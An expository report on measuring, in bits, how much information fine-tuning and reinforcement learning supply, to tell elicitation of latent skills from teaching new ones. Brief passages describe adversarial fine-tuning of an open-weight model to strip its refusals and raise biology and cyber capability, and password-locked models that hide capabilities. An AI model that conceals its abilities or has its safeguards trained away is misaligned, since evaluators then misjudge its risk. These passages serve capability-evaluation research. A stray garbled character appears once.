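# Counting the bits supplied by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to tell elicitation from teaching

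## Elicitation, teaching and what a bit measures

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on much less material, and its scores on particular tasks often rise sharply. The rise can come from *elicitation*, which is training or prompting that brings out a skill the model already has, or from *teaching*, which is training that gives the model a skill it lacked. One proposal for telling them apart is to count the bits of information the training supplied, since picking out an existing behavior should need far fewer bits than building a missing one.

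Test scores from before training are not enough to tell whether the training elicited a skill or taught it. Suppose two models each translate 0 of 100 French words correctly. One had no French in its training data, while the other had a great deal of French and English but responds to a French word by writing more French. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, raises both scores to 90. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, in general, a latent skill and an absent one can look identical at the start, and accuracy improves with more data in both cases.

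The difference between elicitation and teaching matters most when assessing what a model could do after other people have retrained it, especially if it is an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can modify. Someone with a few examples and little computing power can bring out a latent skill, but teaching a missing one is harder. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, acted as an attacker with a seven-figure dollar computing budget and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The release version scored 0.0 on one test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After training that rewarded compliance and added biology material, the model scored above the human expert baseline. It stayed below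 the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a data set to address that weakness. The 0.0 therefore greatly understated what the model could do, while the shortfall on protocols looks like a real gap in ability, at least for that amount of training.

European rules do not separate elicitation from teaching, perhaps deliberately. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), defines "model elicitation" as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range that is likely attainable. Much teaching would fit that definition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's signatories must match the elicitation abilities of potential misusers, and fine-tuning is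 among the listed means. An assessor doing this mainly wants to know how much it takes to get a skill from a model, and a bit count is one way to measure that.

### When a model has a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) complained in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that researchers had used the word "capability" for years without much scrutiny. This report takes its working definition from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, in which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A system *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself effectively provide the skill. In their example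 of translating single words from French to English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French-English dictionary is not.

Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a skill, because nobody may have found the right prompt yet. The definition also leaves out skills that fine-tuning could easily bring out, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. A model could lack a skill in this sense and still show it after training on a handful of examples. The definition therefore suits users who can only send prompts, but does not cover those who hold the weights.

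An older definition does count fine-tuning. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, defines a model as capable of a task if prompting can make it perform the task, if fine-tuning can do so "on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", or if another technique can do so by drawing on latent capabilities without adding new ones. This is closer to what an assessor of open-weight models needs. But the last condition assumes the distinction in dispute, and the limit on data is loose, since a data set a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus could hold many dictionaries.

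Counting bits is one way to tighten both definitions, because it gives a number where the definition relies on a judgment about what is "reasonable". An instruction to imitate a translator takes perhaps a hundred bits to write down. A dictionary takes tens of thousands, and those bits contain the answers to the translation test.

### Two ways to train further

The *base model* is the model before the training under study, usually after pretraining only. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

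In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of answers that someone else has supplied, called *demonstrations*. If the model gave the next token of a demonstration a probability of 0.25, the training step adjusts the parameters to raise that probability, say to 0.5. Each token is a prediction target, so a 200-token demonstration contains 200 targets.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on answers it writes itself rather than on supplied ones. An automatic check, such as comparison with a known result or a unit test, scores each answer. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a problem, ending in a reward. If the model's *pass rate* p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct, is 0.25 on some problem, eight episodes will produce on average two rewards of 1 and six of 0. Training then makes the successful answers more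 likely and the failed ones less likely. An episode may run to thousands of tokens, but its reward is a single number. RLVR requires less of the trainer than SFT does, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one, but the model has to produce something worth rewarding.

### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Three quantities extend the idea to answers that are not equally likely.

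- *Surprisal* is the information in an outcome that had probability p, equal to −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits.
- *Entropy* is the average surprisal of a random outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most tosses are no surprise.
- *KL divergence* is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from one distribution with a code built for another. A code built for a fair coin spends 1 bit on every toss. If the coin is really the nine-in-ten one, 0.47 bits would have been enough, and the divergence is the remaining 0.53.

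The standard loss in SFT is the surprisal of the demonstration's tokens under the model's current predictions. As Donoway and colleagues explain, this is also the length of the code needed to record those tokens using those predictions. When training raises a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, its code shrinks from 2 bits to 1. We can discuss fine-tuning in terms of bits because better prediction is equivalent to a shorter description.

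### Ten bits against fifty-four thousand

Suppose a pretrained model has 1,024 equally likely behaviors when it sees a French word, such as continuing the sentence, defining the word in French, or translating it into German or English. Singling out one of them takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, or ten well-chosen yes/no answers. If training moves all the probability onto translation into English, the KL divergence of the trained model's choice from the base model's is also 10 bits. If the base model had already given that behavior a probability of 1/8, the divergence would be 3 bits.

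Suppose the model that has never been trained on French has to learn which of 5,000 English words goes with which of 5,000 French ones, and that the pairing is arbitrary, so resemblances between words don't help. The first French word has 5,000 possible partners, the second 4,999, and so on, which gives 5,000! possible pairings. Specifying one of them takes log₂(5,000!) bits, which is about 54,200, or just under 11 bits per word. No training method can use fewer bits on average, because a shorter message could not distinguish all the pairings. The model also has to store the pairing. In controlled experiments with facts of the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the word list would take up about 27,000 parameters.

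The comparison supports a firm conclusion only when the training material carries few bits. If it carried only 1,000 bits, it cannot have supplied the whole pairing, and a model that now translates all 5,000 words must have got most of them from elsewhere. A large amount of training data is not evidence of teaching, because most of its bits may have little to do with the behavior. For example, a single demonstration of 200 tokens may have a surprisal of several hundred bits under the base model, even though only 10 bits were needed to select the behavior and the rest concern the wording of that particular answer. The total shows how much the model could have taken in. Measuring what it did take in requires a further calculation, such as *excess description length* (EDL), which subtracts the bits that the finished model would still need for new examples.

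A yes/no label can occasionally supply far more than one bit. If only one of the 1,024 behaviors is consistent with "yes" on some test input, a "yes" label has a probability of 1/1,024 and a surprisal of 10 bits, and it identifies the behavior. Donoway and colleagues use a case like this to explain how one example can unlock a skill. They also write that the information a label gives about which of m rules is correct can be as large as log m even when the label's own entropy is small. This cannot be true on average, which is what their formula (the mutual information) expresses, because the mutual information of two variables never exceeds the entropy of either. In the example, the label is "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, and it yields about 0.011 bits on average. A label that splits the candidates in half yields 1 bit every time, which is the highest average possible for a yes/no label. A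 written demonstration is not subject to this limit because it can take far more than two values.

### Bits relative to what?

The 10-bit count in the example is correct only if the model can already produce all 1,024 behaviors. Any such count depends on the starting model and on the procedure for turning bits into changed behavior.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, build this dependence into their definition. They measure a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, where the program can use a particular model's weights without counting them toward its length. The program contains whatever adapts the model, whether that is a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of added weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, their pretrained models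 scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. It seems unlikely that so short a program taught the model arithmetic. However, the figure counts only the finished program, not the training data or the search used to find it.

The number of bits needed depends on the starting model. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score from the pretrained checkpoint. After the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. Part of the reason may be that the later training included the GSM8K training problems, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, and so had already supplied some of the information the model needed.

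The bit count depends just as much on the procedure used to measure it. Some researchers have compressed the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights to roughly 1 bit per parameter, and taken this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits. The entire GSM8K training set used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues takes up about 30 million bits, a hundredth as much, and anyone with the base model and the training code could recreate the change from it. The true minimum is uncomputable, so all such figures are upper bounds. Donoway and colleagues show that two training algorithms can give different values of EDL for the same data and model, for instance because one uses a higher learning rate and predicts worse early on. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead counts trained parameters,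 and suggests this as a possible way to separate elicitation from teaching. Numbers from these different schemes are not comparable without a conversion.

The distinction between elicitation and teaching may be one of degree. *Bits That Count* (2026), an experimental study that uses EDL, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that the two leave different patterns as the data grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, however, found no principled number of bits below which an adaptation counts as superficial, and reported the whole curve of program length against score. For Olmo3-32B the curve runs from 72.2% at 4,358 bits to 78.4% at about 1.2 million, so the last six points took some 275 times as many bits as everything before them. The two findings can both hold if clear cases lie far apart and others fall in between.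 A model with partial knowledge of French might narrow each of the 5,000 words to two equally likely candidates. Picking the right ones would then take up to 5,000 bits, which is 500 times as many as choosing a behavior takes and less than a tenth of what learning the list from nothing takes.

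## How many bits a reward carries per episode

A plain RLVR run gives the model only problems and rewards from outside. In the earlier example of eight answers to one problem, two answers receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, from each reward to get that answer's *advantage*, which is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It also computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. It then multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage, adds up the results and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum.

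Researchers call this a *policy gradient* method, where the "policy" is the model's probabilities for what to write next. The best-known one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives the simplest version of the update in three lines of code. They average the rewards, subtract the average from each reward, and weight each answer's log-probability by the difference.

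The advantage is a single number for the whole answer. If a 5,000-token solution fails because of one algebra mistake, the update pushes down, with the same weight, the probability of the mistaken tokens and of the thousands of correct tokens around them.

### The one-bit argument

The claim that an episode supplies about one bit comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. According to the article, supervised training supplies O(number of tokens) bits per episode, so the bits grow in proportion to the episode's length. Policy-gradient training supplies O(1) bits, which means the number stays below a fixed limit however long the episode gets, because all the learning depends on the advantage, which comes from one reward. When episodes run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning absorbs roughly 1,000 times less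 information per token than supervised training.

Schulman and colleagues then added up the bits for two training runs. In their own run on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model gave 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which makes about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, went through 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers per question. At one bit per episode, that makes 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The article uses these totals to explain why LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small added matrix product and leaves the original weights frozen) can keep up with full training in reinforcement learning.

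There is also a short proof. Let R be the reward function, meaning the rule that decides which answers pass, and treat it as unknown. One update has the form G = S × Adv, where S is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and Adv is the advantage. S depends on the current weights and on the answer that the model happened to sample, and given the training so far, neither of these depends on R. Anything the update reveals about R must therefore come through Adv:

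I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy, and B is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. S has one entry per trainable weight, but it does not depend on the reward function, so it adds no information about that function beyond what the advantage provides.

Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning* reached a similar bound, which Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning*, summarizes as log₂ B, where B is the batch size. The two readings of B are related, because subtracting a group's mean makes the number of possible advantages grow with the group. Sixteen pass-or-fail rewards allow 31 different advantages, or almost 5 bits each. But the advantages share those bits, because each depends on the other answers' rewards as well as its own. Sixteen binary rewards have only 2¹⁶ combinations, so the whole group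 carries at most 16 bits, or one per episode.

### Most rewards carry less than a bit

A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. At a pass rate of p, the average is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table compares this with the surprisal of a correct answer that someone else supplies, and with the chance that a group of 16 sampled answers contains both passes and failures.

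| Pass rate p | Average bits in one reward, H(p) | Surprisal of a supplied correct answer, −log₂ p | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 9.97 | 0.016 |

The last column matters because the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If all 16 answers fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. A group of G answers changes the model only if its outcomes differ, which has probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, the trainer has to sample nearly seven groups of 16 on average, or about 108 answers, to get one group that changes the weights. At that rate, sixteen failures provide about 0.23 bits of evidence that those answers are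 wrong, but the update doesn't use it.

Wasted groups are common in practice. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, trained Qwen3 models on software and math problems with eight attempts per problem. In their ordinary GRPO runs, on average only 26 to 31 of the 64 groups in a batch of software problems were usable, and 61 to 66 of the 128 in a batch of math problems. To push pass rates toward one half, they started new attempts from the opening part of a successful attempt if most had failed, and from the opening part of a failed one if most had passed. With this change, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary run's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, after 170 steps instead of 300.

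Since H(p) is symmetric, the model should learn as little from a problem it nearly always solves as from one it nearly always fails. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues on a smaller math model fits this prediction. The ordinary run took 211 steps to reach its peak training score. Helping the model with only the hard problems cut that to 186, and handicapping it on the easy ones as well cut it to 110. Zhu and colleagues did not estimate how much these step counts vary between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

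A toy task shows more starkly how little information a yes-or-no reward carries when one answer is much more likely than the other. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs in which a model had to memorize a random number between 1 and N. When the model was shown the number, the episodes needed did not grow with N. When it was told only whether its guess was right, they grew in proportion to N. With N = 1,024, even a guesser who never repeats a number needs about 512 tries on average, whereas ten replies of "too high" or "too low" would be enough to find the number.

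### Comparing a reward with a supplied answer

At a pass rate of 0.001, the surprisal of a supplied correct answer is almost 900 times the average information in a reward. A full written demonstration has even higher surprisal because its wording is also partly unpredictable. In the top row of the table, rewards seem to do better, with 0.47 bits against 0.15 for a supplied answer. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel plotted these two curves in an essay on the information inefficiency of reinforcement learning, and concluded that reinforcement learning does better than supervised learning over the upper half of pass rates.

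Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast website objected that the two curves measure different things. The reward curve averages over passing and failing, while −log₂ p covers only the case in which the answer with probability p is right. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these are also the chances of each being right. Being told the right answer then yields 1.49 bits on average, while sampling one answer and learning only whether it was right yields 0.91 bits. The reward never yields more on average, though the two methods tie when there are only two possible answers, because "wrong" then identifies the other one.

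This example also shows that H(p) is slightly too high. The pass rate is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and H(0.38) is 0.96 bits, not 0.91. Some of the reward's unpredictability comes from not knowing which answer the model will sample, which is unrelated to the problem.

The overcount becomes large when a model attempts the same problem many times. Suppose that half of 32 attempts end in "12" and the other half in "15". If the checker looks only at the final answer, and only one final answer is correct, then the 32 rewards together reveal only whether it is 12, 15 or neither. That is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, rather than 32. If all 32 final answers were different, there would still be only 33 possible outcomes, or about 5 bits. By this count, the MATH run supplied at most about 50,000 bits about its answer key, rather than 320,000. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote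 that GRPO has models make hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. If the answer to a task is a whole number from 0 to 999, no number of attempts can reveal more than 10 bits about it. This cap does not apply to programs checked by unit tests, because many different programs can pass.

### Bits per unit of computation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord divides the bits by the work needed to get them. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if nothing else is known, and about 11 once a model has learned how common each token is. Ord estimates that it takes about 3 for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, so it receives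 less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an episode might need a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour or more. He concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

One of Ord's supporting calculations is weak. He estimates that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, divides their storage capacity by 10¹³ training tokens to get about 3 bits per token, and treats the match with his other estimate as a sanity check. This counts each parameter as about 30 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the same model could store only 0.2 bits per token. This correction, about fifteenfold, makes little difference to a millionfold gap but would greatly reduce a thousandfold one.

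Patel's essay adds a second factor, the number of samples obtained per unit of computation. Multiplying it by the bits in each sample gives the bits per unit of computation, and Patel argues that both factors are small at low pass rates. His example is a model that must complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000. Supervised training supplies "blue", which has a surprisal of about 17 bits. Reinforcement learning samples some other word, such as "halcyon", and marks it wrong, and the average reward carries about 0.0002 bits. The updates are also erratic, because most batches contain no success and the occasional batch that contains one produces a sudden jump. Patel uses the same reasoning to explain why self-play has worked so well in games, where a player whose opponent is about equally good wins about half the time.

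To show how much of training this affects, Patel plotted the bits against the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, assuming that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. On that scale, rewards are informative only in a small range at the high end. Several commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast website disputed the assumption. They pointed out that scaling laws describe a model's loss, and that the error rate, rather than the pass rate, arguably changes by equal factors. A plot against the logarithm of the error rate would instead stretch out the range of pass rates from 90% to 99%. One commenter suggested a simpler claim, which is enough for the argument, that the pass rate for many hard tasks is very low during most of training.

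Ord cautions that the figures are ceilings, and that a model may not learn everything available under either method. Ord also notes that the bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post that describes itself as speculative, uses this difference in value to explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining practically never does. It proposes that most of the bits in pretraining go toward predicting tokens that have no bearing on the task, whereas every bit of reward concerns success.

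This is plausible because ten steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 episodes per step supply at most 5,120 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used slightly less, a 4,358-bit program, to raise Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on grade-school math.

Ord also tries to reconcile the low bit count with the success of reasoning models by suggesting that reinforcement learning improves a narrower range of abilities. It made DeepMind's game-playing agents superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Ord expects reasoning models to improve greatly on the subjects companies train them on and to show fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The bit count alone does not settle this hypothesis, since a few bits could select a habit that helps everywhere, such as checking one's work. In a follow-up, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated that an improvement that once took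 100 times as much pretraining would take something like 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord calls this an educated guess based on several clues and says only that it is consistent with the information argument.

### When a rare answer succeeds

In a single episode, a reward for a one-in-a-million solution supplies far more bits than a reward for an ordinary one, and some researchers have raised this as an objection to the one-bit ceiling. But the near-certain failures bring the average down, as with the rare "yes" label among 1,024 behaviors. Rare successes therefore don't change the calculation for a long run, although a handful of episodes can supply most of its bits. At a pass rate of 0.001, 1,000 attempts supply about 11.4 bits on average, and about 10 of those come from successes.

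When only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15/16 and each failure's is −1/16. The update is then close to a supervised step with the model's own successful answer as the demonstration.

This helps explain why, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse than policy gradients. SFT gives a target at every token, so it would do much better if bits per token were what mattered. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is that the answers passed. The KL divergence of a model's successful answers from its answers in general is exactly −log₂ p bits, and finding one success takes 1/p attempts on average. Filtering therefore yields −p log₂ p bits per attempt, which is always less than H(p) because it leaves out the failures. At a pass rate of 0.5, filtering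 yields half a bit per attempt and the full set of rewards yields one. The dense loss adds no information about the task, and leaving out the failures may be part of the reason filtering does worse.

The same calculation applies to a demonstration that a trainer finds by sampling from the model. Its surprisal is high, but finding it took many attempts. Demonstrations have a real advantage in bits when they come from a source other than the model, such as a human expert or a stronger model.

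### Richer rewards

The one-bit limit applies to a pass-or-fail reward given once per episode. If the reward is instead the number of unit tests a program passed out of ten, it has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. A checker that marked each of 50 reasoning steps right or wrong could supply up to 50 bits.

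The training algorithm has to keep such marks separate to benefit from them. If it adds the 50 marks into one score before computing the advantage, only 51 values are possible and the limit drops to 5.7 bits. In Lu's account of Li's analysis, giving each step its own advantage raises the limit to the entropy of the rewards. Finding a reliable source of marks is harder. Patel cites DeepSeek's R1 paper on why good step-by-step rewards for language models have been difficult to build.

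In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores every token by comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites a comparison by the developers of Qwen3, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 math competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours. The student learned from its own answers in both cases, so the denser feedback is a likely reason for the difference. But that feedback also came from a teacher that was already good at these problems, and a pass-or-fail check doesn't supply that knowledge.

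*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no stronger teacher. Many checkers produce text as well as a verdict, such as an error message naming the line where a program divided by zero. The method adds this text to the model's context and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in its failed attempt. Tokens receive a negative advantage if the added text makes them less likely and a positive one if it makes them more likely. On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, and the method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many sampled answers. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the single-number reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

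Another of their experiments suggests that how much a model learns depends on more than the number of bits. On science questions and tool-use tasks where the checker returned only a score, they used a successful attempt from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. Average accuracy was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. The checker gave the same kind of reward in both cases, so the extra accuracy cannot have come from more bits per episode. It more likely came from using the bits better, by working out which tokens had caused the failure. GRPO evidently leaves some of the available information unused even when it gets only one bit.

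### Information from inside the episode

Many models now run code, open files and search the web during an episode. All the text they get back is information from outside the model, but a count of rewards leaves it out. Patel compares this with an entrepreneur whose company fails. The failure is one bit, and nearly everything the founder learned came from events along the way.

An ordinary policy gradient can also put information that the agent reads during an episode into the weights. Suppose an agent searches a company's documents for a six-digit part number, copies it into its answer and passes. The reward carries at most one bit on average, but the update makes the model more likely to write those six digits, which are about 20 bits. The proof in *LoRA Without Regret* assumes that the answer's gradient, S, is independent of the reward function, so it does not cover this case if the search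 results are correlated with what the checker will accept. The assumption also fails when a failed unit test prints the expected output and the agent uses it in its next attempt. The limit then becomes the entropy of the advantage plus the information S carries about the reward function.

It is unclear how much of this the model retains. Policy-gradient training computes the gradient only for tokens that the model wrote, so it does not train the model to predict the search results. The part number was also already in the context when the agent wrote it, so the update may strengthen the habit of copying from search results more than it strengthens memory of the number. Thinking Machines notes that algorithms that train a model to predict its observations could extract far more information from each episode, and that the one-bit claim may hold only for policy gradients. Even with policy gradients,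 the number of episodes is a safe upper limit on the bits supplied only if nothing the model reads during an episode depends on the answer.

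## Whether a few reward bits can produce a new skill

A reinforcement learning run that supplies only a few thousand bits may still have taught the model something new, rather than just brought out what was already there. The bit count puts a hard limit on some kinds of learning, such as memorizing a table of random facts, but not on learning skills that the model can work out from rules it already has.

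### The counting argument

Suppose a developer fixes the starting model, training algorithm, prompts and random seed, then trains the model on B pass-or-fail rewards. These choices determine the model's first answers. The rewards for those answers determine the first update, which determines the next answers, and so on. Two runs with the same sequence of rewards therefore end with the same weights. B rewards can form only 2^B different sequences, so the run can end in at most 2^B different models.

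The limit holds even when later answers depend on earlier rewards. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) uses the same reasoning in a proof about algorithms that query a model. As long as the replies so far agree, a deterministic algorithm is in the same state and makes the same next query. The limit also holds when the seed is chosen at random, because it holds for every seed and so for the average over seeds.

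Having only a few reward bits is an obstacle to learning arbitrary content, meaning content that nobody could work out from what the developer fixed. For example, the arbitrary French word list from earlier takes about 54,200 bits to specify. If all pairings are equally likely and the run supplies 10,000 bits, the chance that the final model gets the whole list right is at most 1 in 2^44,200.

A些 few bits can raise a model's score by more than they would if each bit taught it one fact. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no facts, each settled by a coin toss, and the training run supplies 100 bits. A model that learned 100 of the facts and guessed the rest would score 55% on average. The highest possible average is about 68%, because the 100 bits can instead select, from 2^100 answer sheets prepared in advance, the one that best matches the facts.

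Developers add a few more bits when they train several times and keep the best result. According to a lemma in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), choosing one of N finished candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the checker, so picking the best of eight runs adds at most three. The paper notes that this doesn't limit the improvement, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. So the counting argument can't establish that a model learned nothing new, because it limits how many final models are possible but not how good each one can be.

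Experiments with facts fit the argument. *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou and An, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to add new facts to a model. Because a model's own attempts fail on facts it has never seen, the method puts a correct answer among the attempts, which supplies the missing bits directly. When a model already stores the facts, rewards alone can raise its accuracy substantially. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, from 30.2% to 46.4%. On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. This is probably because the model had stored many of the Natural Questions answers but few of the SimpleQA answers, though low accuracy alone can't show that a fact is missing.

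### AlphaZero

Chess differs from a list of random facts because its rules determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by trying every continuation to the end of the game. A count of bits measures only the program's length, so perfect play takes few bits to describe given the rules, even though the program would run for far longer than anyone could wait.

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a system can acquire such a skill without examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how its neural network started with random weights and played against itself. For each position, the network assigned higher probabilities to moves it rated as more promising and estimated who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to explore possible continuations, running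 800 simulations per move in training. At the end of each game, the program applied the rules to score the result as −1, 0 or +1. Training then moved the network's win estimates toward the actual results and its move probabilities toward those the search produced.

The chess version played 44 million training games in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Elicitation can't explain this, because the network started with random weights and had no chess skill to bring out.

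A chess game can end in a win, draw or loss, so its result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games therefore supplied at most 70 million bits, or just under 9 megabytes. That is about 13 times the 5.3 million bits of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, so AlphaZero did not learn from only a few rewards. The separate versions for other games played 24 million games of shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 21 million games of Go.

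Counted as information from outside, however, the results supplied zero bits, not 70 million. The training program already contained the rules, so with the seed fixed, anyone could have computed all 44 million results by running it. (Small timing differences between machines might change the games, but they carry no information about chess.) With zero bits, the counting argument allows only one final model, and that model played better chess than Stockfish.

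The training algorithm didn't already contain the skill either. Silver and colleagues used almost the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The setups differed mainly in the rules, which fit on a few pages, and in how the developers encoded the board and the moves.

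AlphaZero is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on language models. Its network learned from the search at every position, not only from the result of the game. Training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, almost 3 billion in all, and each position came with target probabilities for the possible moves. Plain GRPO has no such search to learn from. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator of its task, which a model that repairs software or plans an experiment usually lacks.

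### How computation makes information usable

AlphaZero learned to play chess well through self-play, given only the rules. Standard information theory seems to rule this out, because processing data can't increase the information it contains about anything else, and the output of a short program has a short description, namely the program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to illustrate what is wrong with this conclusion. The usual measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could derive a strong chess player from the rules. For that observer, the player contains almost no information beyond the rules themselves.

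Their alternative gives the observer a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions. The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to the observer.

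Both quantities can grow through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator, for example, expands a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's ordinary entropy is still k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its apparent randomness rises by nearly n − k bits for an observer without the time to reverse the process. The generator creates only noise, whereas other computations also create structure.

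Finzi and colleagues showed that rules that take the same number of bits to name can give a model very different amounts to learn. They used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high.

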